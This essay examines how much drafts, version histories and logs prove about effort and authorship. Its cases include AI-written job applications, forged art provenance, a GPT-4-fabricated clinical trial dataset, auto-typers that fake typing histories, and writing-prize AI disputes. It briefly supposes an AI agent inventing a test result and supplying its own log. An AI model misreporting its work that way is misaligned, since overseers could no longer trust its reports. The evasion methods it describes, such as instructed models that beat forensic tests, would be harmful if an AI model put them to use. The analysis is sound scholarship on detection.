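Job applicants gained access to programs that could write their cover letters, and three research teams measured what followed. Employers had used cover letters to judge applicants' effort, much as a reader might use a process record, even though a letter doesn't show how it was written. A letter that engaged with the details of a job suggested that the applicant had taken some trouble, because few applicants would have written one otherwise.

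Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post short tasks and workers reply with a price and a brief written proposal. They used about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, for jobs with budgets between $30 and $250. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that proposals mattered so much there because employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes and have little else to judge applicants by.

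Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model grade each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the post closely and understood how complex the task was. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific answers counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. If a proposal was more than 96 percent identical to another by the same worker, it got zero on the job-specific questions. On a small sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

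They also used the site's click data to measure the time between a worker's first opening a job post and submitting a proposal, which they treated as effort. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, this averaged about a minute and a half. The signal took little time to produce, but workers who sent proposals in bulk evidently did not think it was worth it.

In that period, workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more. This also held across proposals by the same worker, so the pattern wasn't only due to careful people writing well. Among workers who were hired, tailoring and time both predicted whether they finished the job with a five-star rating. When Galdin and Silbert controlled for time, the contribution of tailoring fell by about 41 percent, which suggests that employers had been using the proposal as a proxy for effort they couldn't see.

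In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a tailored proposal at one click. Employers cannot tell who has used it.

| Freelancer.com coding jobs | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Tailoring predicts a five-star finish | Yes | No detectable relation |
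| Time spent on the application predicts a five-star finish | Yes | Yes |

Proposals written with the site's tool had an average tailoring score of 11.88, and those that took longer to write tended to be slightly less tailored. Galdin and Silbert write in their abstract that employers would pay for tailoring before language models "but not after", but they estimate that the effect of a given difference in score on hiring fell by almost two thirds, not to zero. Scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about a worker from a high score.

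The last row of the table is the most useful for process records because it uses one, an independent log of how long a worker spent on an application. The logged time predicted good work nearly as well after the tool arrived as before, while the text lost its predictive power. This doesn't show that logs resist forgery, because employers never saw the times and workers had nothing to gain by inflating them. If the site displayed the times beside each bid, a worker could inflate them by opening a post and waiting before pressing the button.

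Galdin and Silbert also estimated who would lose if proposals became completely uninformative. They built a model of the market from pre-ChatGPT data, inferring each worker's ability from price and effort. They then simulated the market without proposals, so that employers could judge workers only by price and visible characteristics such as reputation. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often, and average wages fell by 5 percent. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not easily underbid the rest, and visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

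These changes in hiring are results of a simulation, though Stafford reports them as if they had happened. The simulation is an extreme case, because real proposals kept some of their influence. Its results are better read as an estimate of what the signal had been worth.

### How employers adjusted

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the arrival of the writing tool on the same site. They used 5.8 million bids on web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, which scored how far a letter and a job post shared distinctive words.

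Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so Cui and her co-authors used a difference-in-differences design. They took the change in tailoring among workers with access and subtracted the change among workers without it, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. However, OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool, and it may have helped one group more than the other. The comparison is therefore valid only if any such difference had settled by the time the tool arrived.

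In this comparison, access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Many workers with access rarely used the tool, and the estimated effect of using it was much larger, at 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had written the most generic letters gained the most. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (on this site, a private message from the employer) by about 5 percent, but that result did not hold up in robustness checks.

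The study's headline figure, a 52 percent drop in the link between tailoring and callbacks (51 percent in an earlier version of the paper), comes from a separate comparison of all bids before and after the launch. Because this comparison has no control group, it can't separate the effect of the site's tool from the effects of GPT-4 or growing public awareness of AI writing. It is still a persuasive measure of how much less employers relied on tailored letters. The drop appeared in the first month and lasted through the period studied. It was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site (51 percent) than among those who had not (about 28 percent).

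The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for workers who did not use the tool, by 36 percent, compared with 70 percent for letters written with it. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead. But an employer who cannot tell which letters were written with AI has to trust all of them less, so applicants who still wrote every word themselves benefited less from tailoring their letters. In the example of the 1,000 essays, honest students lost credibility in the same way when more of their classmates forged histories.

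Employers turned to evidence that the tool could not produce. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the site, grew 22 percent stronger. This may have protected employers, and Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs led to a hire or in wages over the following months. That outcome is milder than the simulated one, as would be expected if letters still carried some information and work histories replaced some of what they had lost. Relying on work histories is less good for newcomers, who have none to show. Universities that stop trusting essays and rely on a student's earlier record could put new students in the same position.

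The time spent on a letter was informative here too. Workers submitted over three quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of generating them. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44 percent. Workers probably edit more when a job suits them, so the extra minutes may not have caused the extra offers.

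### Graduates, recruiters and the value of knowing

Both Freelancer.com studies concern short tasks for strangers. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran two experiments on applications for entry-level jobs at large companies. In the first, in spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a cover letter to one of four firms. Only half could use ChatGPT 3.5. Two recruiters from the chosen firm graded each letter without knowing about the experiment.

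In an experiment with 137 students, access to ChatGPT raised the overall grade of cover letters by about 0.22 standard deviations, with the largest gains among the weakest letters. It had no detectable effect on recruiters' willingness to invite the students to an interview, though with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. ChatGPT mostly improved introductions and closing paragraphs, while recruiters cared most about clarity and the section on motivation. In SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, co-author Zaccaria calls the results a conservative estimate because the experiment used a model far weaker than current ones.

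This result is compatible with the Freelancer.com findings. A tool can make letters less informative without helping its users, because readers may discount what it improves. The experiment measured the benefit to individual applicants, whereas the 52 percent fall was in how much employers across a whole market relied on tailoring.

In the second experiment, 401 recruiters each graded five letters from the first. The researchers told one group that some letters had involved ChatGPT and asked which. These recruiters were right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. Another group learned exactly which letters had involved it. They became more willing to interview applicants who had written without help, especially those who wrote the best letters, but did not mark down the letters written with ChatGPT. The finding about the best letters rests on only four letters, two written with ChatGPT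 and two without, so it needs repeating.

The recruiters in the second group were reliably told how each applicant wrote the letter, which real recruiters never are. They acted on this information, which suggests that a trustworthy record of the writing process would help good writers. It would help applicants who used ChatGPT just as much if they could pass as having written without it, so employers who began asking for proof of unaided writing would give those applicants a reason to forge it.

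### From cover letters to process records

The reasoning in these studies about who else could have produced the evidence also applies to version histories. A version history is informative as long as few people who skipped the work would fake one, just as a tailored letter was informative as long as few careless applicants would spend the time to write one. Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within the first month, so an earlier measurement of reliability can quickly go out of date.

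The percentages for job applications do not apply to students' version histories. An employer reads a letter to judge ability and interest, and a freelancer who lets the site's tool write it has not necessarily claimed to have written it. A student who submits a version history has to supply more than the text, and she makes a more specific claim, that these steps took place and produced this text.

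Applicants submit only the text of a cover letter, and the site's tool let them generate it with a click. Language models have made many student essays almost as easy to produce. Inventing drafts, false starts and timings that agree with one another and with the finished text could still take a lot of work, even when producing the text itself takes none.

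## Why a consistent fake used to be hard to make

Most of the work in forging a process record is making it consistent. Anyone can write one false diary entry in a minute, but a student who invents two weeks of drafts has to make them agree with one another, with the finished essay, and with whatever other people know about those two weeks. Language models have made it far easier to keep the drafts consistent with one another and with the essay, but they help much less with matching what other people know.

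### Three kinds of agreement

*Agreement within the record* means that no entry contradicts another. If the record shows a student deleting a paragraph on Tuesday, it can't show her editing it on Wednesday. If she noted finding a source in the second week, that source can't appear in a draft from the first week.

*Agreement with the product* means that the recorded steps lead to the finished work. A writer's last saved version has to match the essay she hands in, and an agent that invents a test result has to invent one that its final code could have produced.

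*Agreement with records held by others* means that the fake has to match every record outside the forger's own file, such as the library's list of loans, the clock on Google's servers, her tutor's copy of a draft she emailed, or the register of an exam she sat on the afternoon she claims to have spent rewriting her introduction.

When the work is honest, the drafts, the essay and other people's records agree because the same events produced them all. A forger has to create each point of agreement deliberately.

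### Counting the possible contradictions

Any two entries in a record could contradict each other. A record with *n* entries has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of entries, so doubling the number of entries roughly quadruples the number of possible contradictions.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest writer spends 15 minutes on the work behind each entry, and a forger needs ten seconds to compare two fake entries and fix any contradiction.

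| Entries | Pairs | Honest work | Checking every pair of a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 2.5 hours | 8 minutes |
| 40 | 780 | 10 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 181 | 16,290 | 45 hours | 45 hours |
| 400 | 79,800 | 100 hours | 222 hours |

Honest work grows in proportion to the number of entries, but the work of checking a fake's entries against each other grows with the square of that number. Past 181 entries, the checking alone takes longer than the honest work would. This is the best argument that a rich record is hard to fake. If a forger skips the checking and one pair of entries in a thousand contains a contradiction, a fake with 40 entries has about a 46 percent chance of containing none, and one with 100 entries has less than a 1 percent chance.

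The number of pairs somewhat overstates the difficulty. Some pairs, such as a typo corrected on Monday and a title changed on Thursday, can hardly contradict each other. A methodical forger can also write a timeline first and compare each new entry only with that, which takes *n* comparisons. Few people are that methodical about a lie, but those who are avoid the many comparisons a forger faces when inventing entries one by one.

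When a language model writes a whole record in a single session, it produces each entry with the finished essay and all the earlier entries in its input, so nobody has to go back over 780 pairs of entries. A student can also ask it for a timeline of the imaginary fortnight and then for entries based on that timeline. The fake entries then share a source, much as honest entries share real events. The computation still grows with the length of the record, but it takes only minutes and costs the student little money. The advantage shrinks if she has the entries written in separate sessions, because the model's input then lacks the text that each new entry must agree with. Models also make mistakes, especially with dates and sums.

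### Working backwards from the answer

Backward generation means inventing a record of steps by working back from the finished product. It is usually much easier than taking the steps, because the forger doesn't have to discover anything. Someone who wants a film of herself solving a Rubik's cube can film herself scrambling a solved one and play the film in reverse. A student with a finished essay can spoil a good sentence, drop a paragraph, save the result as an earlier draft, and repeat. The drafts improve when read in reverse order, and they are consistent with the essay because she started from it. This method tends to leave out the material that honest writers try and then abandon, so she has to invent that separately.

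Cryptography has an exact version of the same trick. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined the zero-knowledge proof, an exchange in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, describes the result as highly convincing evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof of it.

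One example in Goldwasser and her co-authors' paper uses square numbers in clock arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by some number *x* counts. If *x* is 7, the squares are 1, 2 and 4 (3 × 3 is 9, which leaves 2), and 3 is not a square. Anyone can list the squares when *x* is small, but when *x* is the product of two huge primes, nobody knows a fast general way to recognise squares without knowing those primes. In the example, a prover who can recognise them wants to convince a verifier that some number *y* is not a square.

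1. The verifier tosses a coin and hides the result.
2. He picks a random number and squares it. If the coin came up tails, he also multiplies the result by *y*. He sends the prover the remainder.
3. The prover replies "heads" if the number she received is a square and "tails" if it isn't.
4. They repeat this, say, 20 times.

If *y* isn't a square, multiplying a square by it gives a non-square, so the prover can tell how the coin fell every time. If *y* is a square, she receives a square whichever way the coin fell, so she can only guess. The chance of 20 correct guesses is less than one in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, only the randomness of his own coin tosses.

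Suppose the verifier shows a friend the transcript, with all the coins, numbers and answers. It should not persuade the friend, because the verifier could have written it alone in a few seconds. He would toss 20 coins, compute the numbers from them, and write the correct answer beside each, which he knows because he tossed the coins. Cryptographers call such a procedure a simulator. Its transcripts follow exactly the same probability distribution as real ones, so the likelihood ratio between a real exchange and a made-up one is 1. It even produces a convincing transcript when *y* is a square and the prover's statement is false.

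The verifier was right to be convinced, and the friend is right not to be, although both have the same information on paper. The verifier knows that the prover answered before she could have learned how the coin fell, and the transcript cannot show that. (This example assumes that the verifier follows the rules. If he sent the number 42 instead, he could learn whether it was a square, which he may have had no way to work out. The paper gives a more elaborate protocol for the same problem that removes this loophole.)

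A folder of drafts has much the same weakness as the transcript. If a tutor reads a draft, raises an objection the student could not have foreseen, and gets back a draft that deals with it, she has good evidence that somebody was working on the essay and responding to her. If the student later gives a misconduct panel a folder containing the first draft, a typed copy of the objection and the revised draft, the panel has much weaker evidence, because the student could have written all three the night before the hearing. The tutor's testimony would make up for much of this weakness, provided the panel trusts her. A log of an agent's work raises the same problem for anyone who didn't watch the run and got the log from the agent.

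The analogy with cryptography has limits, which mostly favour the honest student. A simulated transcript matches a real one perfectly because the exchange was designed to make that possible. Nobody has proved that essay drafts can be forged as perfectly, and forged drafts may differ from genuine ones in ways that a good reader can learn to spot. Cryptographers also assume that anyone who can cheat will, which is not true of students.

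The verifier's friend also has nothing to compare the transcript with. Some records contain parts that the forger didn't choose and couldn't have known in advance. Cryptographers use this to turn certain exchanges into documents that do convince strangers. They compute the questions from the prover's earlier messages with a scrambling function, so she can't pick questions to suit answers she has already prepared. A date set by Google's server similarly limits a student, who can write a draft on Friday and claim it's from Tuesday but can't make the server date it Tuesday.

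### John Drewe's archives

Before forgers had software, a forger who needed a fake to match someone else's records often had to get into the building where they were kept. John Drewe, who ran one of the best-known art frauds of the twentieth century, did this for years. According to The Art Newspaper, in 1986 he saw a magazine advertisement from the painter John Myatt offering "genuine fakes" for £150. Drewe commissioned pictures from him in the style of famous modern artists and began inventing histories for them.

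Dealers judge a painting partly by its provenance, the record of who owned it and where it was shown. Drewe could type a false letter of ownership at home, but a careful dealer would look for the picture in the archives of the gallery that had supposedly sold it. So he became a registered reader at the archive of the Tate Gallery in London and at the National Art Library, and paid other people to do research for him. According to Houghton's paper for the library federation IFLA, Drewe slipped a photograph of a forged Giacometti into an album in the Tate's archive that showed works the Hanover Gallery had handled in the 1950s. Houghton also reports that he replaced at least three genuine exhibition catalogues, one from the National Art Library and two from the Tate's library, with forged ones that listed his paintings.

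Drewe had also given the Tate £20,000 to help him get into its archives, prosecutors told the court, according to The Art Newspaper (1998). Sujo and Salisbury write in *Provenance* that he had first offered the Tate two paintings. Myatt had forged them carelessly and panicked at the thought of curators seeing them, so Drewe withdrew them and offered cash instead.

The Art Newspaper (1999) reported that a nude attributed to Giacometti, illustrated in a fake catalogue that Drewe had planted in the National Art Library, sold for $175,000. The planted records even made up for faults in the pictures. One source told The Independent that the works had "an extremely strong provenance", and when a painting looked slightly wrong, some experts assumed the artist had had a bad day.

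Drewe could not have found a lost Giacometti by honest effort, so the price of a painting was the only limit on what was worth spending on visits, gifts and hired researchers. He also had to repeat much of the work for each picture, and every document he planted was physical evidence against him. A dealer who went to the Tate to check one work's history discovered that it was a forgery. The V&A houses the National Art Library, and its *From Artifice to Artefact* describes the forged catalogues as vital to Drewe's downfall. The Independent reported that the court convicted him on seven charges after a five-month trial.

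A language model could now write the text of such a catalogue in seconds, but somebody would still have to place it in the archive. Outside records have therefore lost less of their value as evidence than the forger's own papers, but they keep that value only while the person under scrutiny can't add to or alter them. Once Drewe had planted forged catalogues in the archive, a dealer who checked a painting against it was comparing one of his forgeries with another.

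### A clinical trial made in minutes

A clinical trial's spreadsheet, with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement, is a process record for the published result. In 2023, the eye researchers Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare had GPT-4 fabricate one, using the version of the model that could run statistical analyses. They specified the difference the data should show, and the model produced data for 300 imaginary patients to match. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) reports that the data favoured one of two corneal transplant operations, although a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both up to two years after surgery. Giannaccare said the model needed only minutes.

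The dataset looked right but failed closer inspection. The biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu examined it for the journal *Nature* and found patients whose names did not match their recorded sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no correlation between eye tests before and after surgery. In *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, the epidemiologist Matthias Wjst reports more problems that he found with a quick script. No patient had a missing value, which he considers impossible in real life. Surgeons had supposedly carried out routine operations at weekends, and an implausible number of patients were 17. However, he disagreed with the criticism about the eye tests, saying he wouldn't expect a high correlation between vision before and after the operation.

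The fake failed mostly because details within the record contradicted each other. The model had kept the headline result consistent with the data, as instructed, but it had not matched names to the sex in the next column. Wjst also mentions that, however polished the data, an investigator would find no entry for the trial in any study registry, no written procedures and no backup of the data.

Two years later, a larger team that included Wjst tested how much of the internal evidence a forger could remove (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*). They used GPT-4o to make 12 datasets for three fictional studies, then ran 304 forensic tests on them and found 103 signs of fabrication, including nine errors in calculating ages. The team then built a customised version of the model, with detailed instructions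 for avoiding such signs, and had it make 12 more datasets. Another 304 tests found 14 signs, and four of the new datasets passed as authentic.

This is strong evidence against checks that a forger knows about, because the team wrote the instructions after seeing which tests the first batch had failed. It is weaker evidence against an examiner who uses her own tests, and eight of the 12 improved datasets still showed some flaw. But the instructions, like any shared forging tool, take almost no effort to reuse. The experiment dates from November 2024, and later models are unlikely to be worse at following such instructions.

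Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, explain why several standard checks offer little protection here. One of them, the GRIM test, checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 patients each give a whole-number score, the average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 3.47 must be wrong. The test catches someone who makes up the average directly, but not someone who makes up 20 scores and calculates their average correctly, as a model with a statistics tool routinely does. Mo and colleagues expect detection and evasion to develop together, and any single layer of checks to weaken over time. They argue this from earlier research and report no new experiment, but the 14 signs that remained out of 103 fit the prediction well.

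They would also compare papers with the plans that researchers register before a trial begins. A forger would then need to have registered a plausible trial months or years earlier, a task closer to Drewe's than to GPT-4's. People currently make these comparisons by hand, so few papers are checked this way.

### The check actually made

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal, examined 526 randomised trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He counted such things as duplicated blocks of figures, impossible values and wrong calculations as false data, whether or not the researchers knew about them. He found false data in 44 percent of the trials for which he had the patient spreadsheet and in 2 percent of the rest.

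That comparison is unfair because at first he asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious. In early 2019, the journal began to request them routinely for trials from the countries that submitted the most papers. Comparing all submissions before and after that change avoids most of the problem.

| Trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* | Spreadsheet examined | False data found |
|---|---|---|
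| 314, before the change | 5% | 4% |
| 212, after the change | 65% | 29% |

A good deal of false data had been getting past the journal before the spring of 2019, unless researchers suddenly became much less honest or careful then. Carlisle stresses that the verdicts were his own, but his judgement alone seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise.

The forger's workload changes just as sharply. Carlisle notes that a paper typically reports about ten averages for its patients' characteristics at the start of a trial, whereas the median spreadsheet he received had 4,559 cells. If the editor reads only the paper, a forger needs just ten believable averages and an invented result, and the contents of the spreadsheet don't matter. According to Medical Brief, most journal editors don't ask for the patient data and reviewers don't see it.

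Someone can have a faked data file open and still not notice the signs. Carlisle spent hours editing one trial before he noticed, at its fourth revision, that a column contained repeated sequences of numbers. The trial's authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. Another spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, or nearly 49,000 cells. Copying blocks is about the easiest way to fill that many cells, and he saw the copied segments only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. Three trials by one group of authors had some patients in common, with details such as age or height altered, and he noticed this only when he looked at the three files side by side.

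A rich record makes many checks possible, but only the checks that someone carries out make it harder to forge. Suppose that one of the 780 pairs of entries in the student's 40-entry record conflicts. A teacher who compares 20 pairs at random has less than a 3 percent chance of finding it, so a student who expects such a check has little reason to fix the mistake. Automatic checks also let some errors through. In proof-of-learning, a scheme for showing that someone trained an AI model, a forger only has to get each step within the checker's tolerance.

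An unread record can still worry a forger if someone might read it later. *Anaesthesia* published the trial with 536 patients before Carlisle saw its spreadsheet and found the copying. A forger who leaves a detailed file behind risks being caught by any later test, including tests that nobody has thought of yet.

How much this deters people depends on how likely they think it is that someone will read the record later. The student who could stage a history in two hours would narrowly choose to write her essay herself if the university opened one history in six at random and recognised every fake it opened. She would forge the history if the university opened only one in 50.

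## Drafts and version histories as evidence that a person wrote the text

Teachers were checking version histories before they had reason to worry about language models. In October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Keeler's *Google Docs Draftback to See Typing History* (2022) recommended a browser extension that plays back the edits to a Google document "like a movie". Keeler suggested using it to follow students' progress and detect plagiarism. Plagiarists at that time had usually copied or bought the text, and few would have spent an evening faking a drafting history for it.

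### What a replay shows

Revision History, another extension for teachers, shows how many edits a student made, how long she spent writing and which passages she pasted in. It can also replay the writing as a video.

Teachers draw opposite inferences from these replays. The Telegraph India's *Cat and Mouse Game*, a syndicated New York Times report from June 2026, gives the example of 1,000 words suddenly appearing in a document at 11:59 p.m. Such a block is good evidence that the text came from somewhere else, though not necessarily from a chatbot. Proctorio's *Understanding AI Process Simulation & Academic Integrity*, a blog post from a company that sells exam-monitoring software, warns that AI tools, collaboration and dictation can leave similar histories.

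The other inference is that a student who typed the text slowly, with pauses and corrections, must have composed it. This assumes that nobody would bother to fake the pauses and corrections, which was reasonable when faking them took an evening of dull work.

### Three stages in the price of a fake

Before language models, a student who didn't want to write an essay had to find someone else to write it. A ghostwriter leaves real drafts with real false starts, so the student could buy those too. If the ghostwriter worked in the student's account, even the version history would be genuine, apart from the name on it. But the student had to pay for several hours of another person's work, and pay again for the next essay.

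Whether that cost more than honest work depended on the student. As an invented example, suppose that a 1,000-word essay takes ten hours to write, and that a ghostwriter charges $150 for the essay and its drafts and takes an hour to find and brief. A student who values her time at less than about $17 an hour would lose by hiring the ghostwriter, while one who values it more, because she has more money or less time, would gain. So even then, a folder of drafts met the central claim's condition for only some students in a class.

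After November 2022, a student could get an essay, an outline, reading notes and two rough drafts from a language model with one request, so loose drafts lost much of their value as evidence almost at once. Stanislaus State requires separate notes and outlines, but these now add little evidence unless somebody else saw them at the time, since a model can write them after the essay is finished. Version histories remained better evidence for a while, because someone still had to enter the text.

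Companies then began to sell auto-typers, programs that add a finished text to a document gradually, with pauses, typing errors, deletions and revisions. In December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, Undetectable AI (2023) announced one at $5 a month, or free to subscribers to its other services. Its press release listed Draftback, the extension that Keeler had recommended, among the "document surveillance tools" that the product would get past. The company told customers not to use the auto-typer for academic misconduct, and suggested an innocent use, moving a document typed in other software into Google Docs.

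The market has grown since then. The Times report describes numerous competing auto-typers, many advertised to high school and college students in TikTok and YouTube videos, and says they are a response to teachers' checks of version histories. According to Proctorio, users can make the writing appear to have taken anything from minutes to days.

The table compares the costs for a 1,000-word essay. Only the subscription price comes from a source, and it dates from 2023.

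| How the student gets an essay and a record | Her own time | Money | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes it | 10 hours | None | Assumed |
| Pays a ghostwriter for the essay and drafts | 1 hour | $150 | Assumed |
| Has a language model write the essay, notes and loose drafts | 10 minutes | None | Assumed |
| Does the same, then types the essay in with staged corrections | 2 hours | None | Assumed |
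| Does the same, but leaves the typing to an auto-typer | 10 minutes, plus about 25 minutes unattended | $5 a month | Price from Undetectable AI; running time worked out at 40 words a minute; her own time assumed |

For a student who values her time at $15 an hour, an honest essay that takes ten hours costs $150, and an auto-typed one costs $7.50. The exact assumptions hardly matter, because the auto-typer is cheaper for anyone who values an hour at more than about 51 cents. If the honest essay took only one hour, that threshold would rise to $6 an hour. A month's subscription also covers every other essay due that month.

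A version history for an ordinary take-home essay therefore fails the central claim's condition for nearly every student, at least when the teacher checks only that the text arrived gradually. That doesn't mean nearly every student will forge one. When the student in the earlier example needed two hours to stage a history, a 15 percent chance of exposure was enough to keep her honest. With an auto-typer, forging takes her the equivalent of half an hour, and the chance needed rises to about 17 percent.

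The small difference suggests that saving time is not the main attraction of these products. An auto-typer also breaks up the steady run of typing that Sayers told teachers to look for, and the lower chance of getting caught may encourage forgery more than the time saved does.

An abandoned argument in a version history is harder to fake than typing rhythm. A program can insert a misspelled word without understanding the essay, but an abandoned argument has to be one the writer might plausibly have believed and later rejected. Language models can invent such arguments too, though, and Proctorio expects later tools to simulate research, browsing and note-taking over several days.

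### Software that looks for auto-typers

Several companies now sell software that examines how a text was written. Grammarly, a writing assistant, offers an "authorship" tool that analyses a document's version history to help professors screen for AI misconduct. Turnitin, better known for plagiarism detection, has a product called Clarity that examines the writing process. GPTZero, which sells AI detection, can replay the writing process and rate how natural the typing looks.

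*Which Autotyper Detection Software Is Best?*, an article by Thomas on GPTZero's own site, reports a test of the company's detector on seven popular auto-typers with many different settings. It reports a recall of 97 percent, meaning the detector flagged 97 of every 100 auto-typed samples, and a precision of 99.9 percent, meaning almost every sample it flagged was auto-typed. It gives the overall accuracy as 98.5 percent and says a rival's detector caught 70 percent on the same samples.

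All of these are a vendor's claims about its own product, measured on a benchmark the vendor built, and they need an independent test before a university relies on them in a misconduct case. Even if they are right, the precision would be lower in an ordinary university, where a smaller share of essays would be auto-typed. Together, the three figures imply that about half of the test samples were auto-typed, and that the detector wrongly flagged roughly one human sample in 1,000. If a university received 10,000 essays and students had auto-typed 200 of them, the detector would flag 194 of the 200 and about ten honest essays. About one accusation in 20 would then be false, compared with one in 1,000 in the vendor's test.

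False alarms could also be more common for people who write in unusual ways. GPTZero labels a document "Natural" only if it shows human typing without auto-typing or "unnatural copy-and-paste activity". A student who drafts on her phone and pastes the result into Google Docs could fail to get that label even though she didn't cheat.

If the published rates held in practice, a document typed by a person would be about 33 times as likely to pass as an auto-typed one. A pass would then be strong evidence that a person typed the essay, but not that they composed it, because they could have copied a generated essay by hand. The test also covered only seven products. New ones keep appearing, and their makers have an incentive to study the signs that detectors use.

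Proctorio claims to go beyond the visible history by checking keyboard and browser signals that should show whether a person or a program produced the input. Its post gives no error rates. This approach may well make forgery harder, but it requires software that monitors more than the document.

Some companies sell both tools for checking who wrote a text and tools for evading those checks. The Telegraph India notes that Grammarly has an authorship tool but also lets students generate text, "humanise" it so that it sounds less machine-written, and replace phrases that might set off a detector. Undetectable AI sells a detector, a humaniser and an auto-typer. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Superhuman, the company that makes Grammarly, told the Times that the race between detection and evasion was "ultimately, a dead end".

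Some teachers have stopped relying on either. Entrepreneur's *Students Are Increasingly Using AI to Cheat*, a summary of the Times report, says professors at Harvard have given pen-and-paper tests more weight in final grades. A student can't use an auto-typer in a pen-and-paper test, but the professors also learn less about how well she can develop an argument over two weeks.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

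In 2026, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize had to decide in public how much drafts could prove. The prize, run by the Commonwealth Foundation, had drawn 7,806 entries, and on 12 May the British magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners' stories. Readers soon claimed that AI had written the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026) reports that a commercial detector, Pangram, rated the story as entirely AI-generated. When readers tested the other four winning stories, Pangram flagged two more. Nazir denied using AI, as did Sharon Aruparayil, who wrote one of the other flagged stories and said she could document her process.

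At first the Foundation relied on what the writers told it. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, said in a statement of 19 May, published on the Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) page, that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they used no AI. The Foundation would not run the stories through detectors, because doing so with unpublished fiction raised problems of consent and ownership. Until a reliable method existed, she or any other organiser of the prize would have to "operate on the principle of trust". A bare denial is about the weakest evidence a writer can give, because a false one takes no more effort than a true one, though trust may still be a sensible policy for a writing competition.

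Five weeks later, Farook (2026) said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that Foundation staff had since discussed the creative process in detail with every regional winner and examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. After consulting the judges, the Foundation was satisfied "that AI was not used to write the winning stories". On 30 June, Nazir won the overall prize of £5,000.

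*Granta* ended its 14-year relationship with the Commonwealth Foundation shortly before the Foundation announced its findings, according to The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026), so its departure was not a response to the published verdict on the drafts. The magazine cited its "own editorial integrity" and said it would no longer take part in external publishing partnerships, although it kept the stories on its website. McLennan reverses the order of events in *It's Getting Expensive to Prove You're a Human Artist*, writing that *Granta* quit despite the writers' exoneration. *Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, had earlier asked the chatbot Claude about Nazir's story, and it answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". That answer is also weak evidence, because a chatbot's confident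 opinion about a text is not a tested measurement.

People outside the Foundation's review have seen neither the drafts nor the interviews, so they have to rely on the judgement of an organisation with an interest in defending its own winners. They have less to go on than the verifier's friend, who gets the transcript second-hand. The writers also supplied their material after the accusations, when they had a prize and a reputation to protect, and Farook doesn't explain in the statement whether anyone compared the dates on the files with copies held elsewhere. However, nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of the writers invented a draft.

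The interviews may have been the better evidence, because a writer can't fully prepare for questions about why a character changed between two drafts. Their value depends on how probing the questions were.

Nazir's case also shows why it would be unfair to judge every writing record by the same standard. He told *The Observer* that he writes almost entirely by speech-to-text on an Android phone, then edits lightly with a keyboard. Dictated prose can appear in long stretches with few typed corrections, and software designed around typing patterns might well flag it as unnatural.

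The dispute continued after the award. The Indian Express' *AI scandal fallout* (2026) reports that in August the Foundation postponed the opening of the 2027 prize from the autumn to January to review its processes, entry rules and submission guidelines.

### A second prize and a fuller record

A few months later, the Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar accusation and described its evidence in more detail. In October 2026, an article in *The Atlantic* alleged that Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza might have used AI to write the winning story, "The Blue Fighter". According to the prize's *Press* page, the organisers then interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story, and an independent digital forensic investigator analysed the metadata of the author's drafts.

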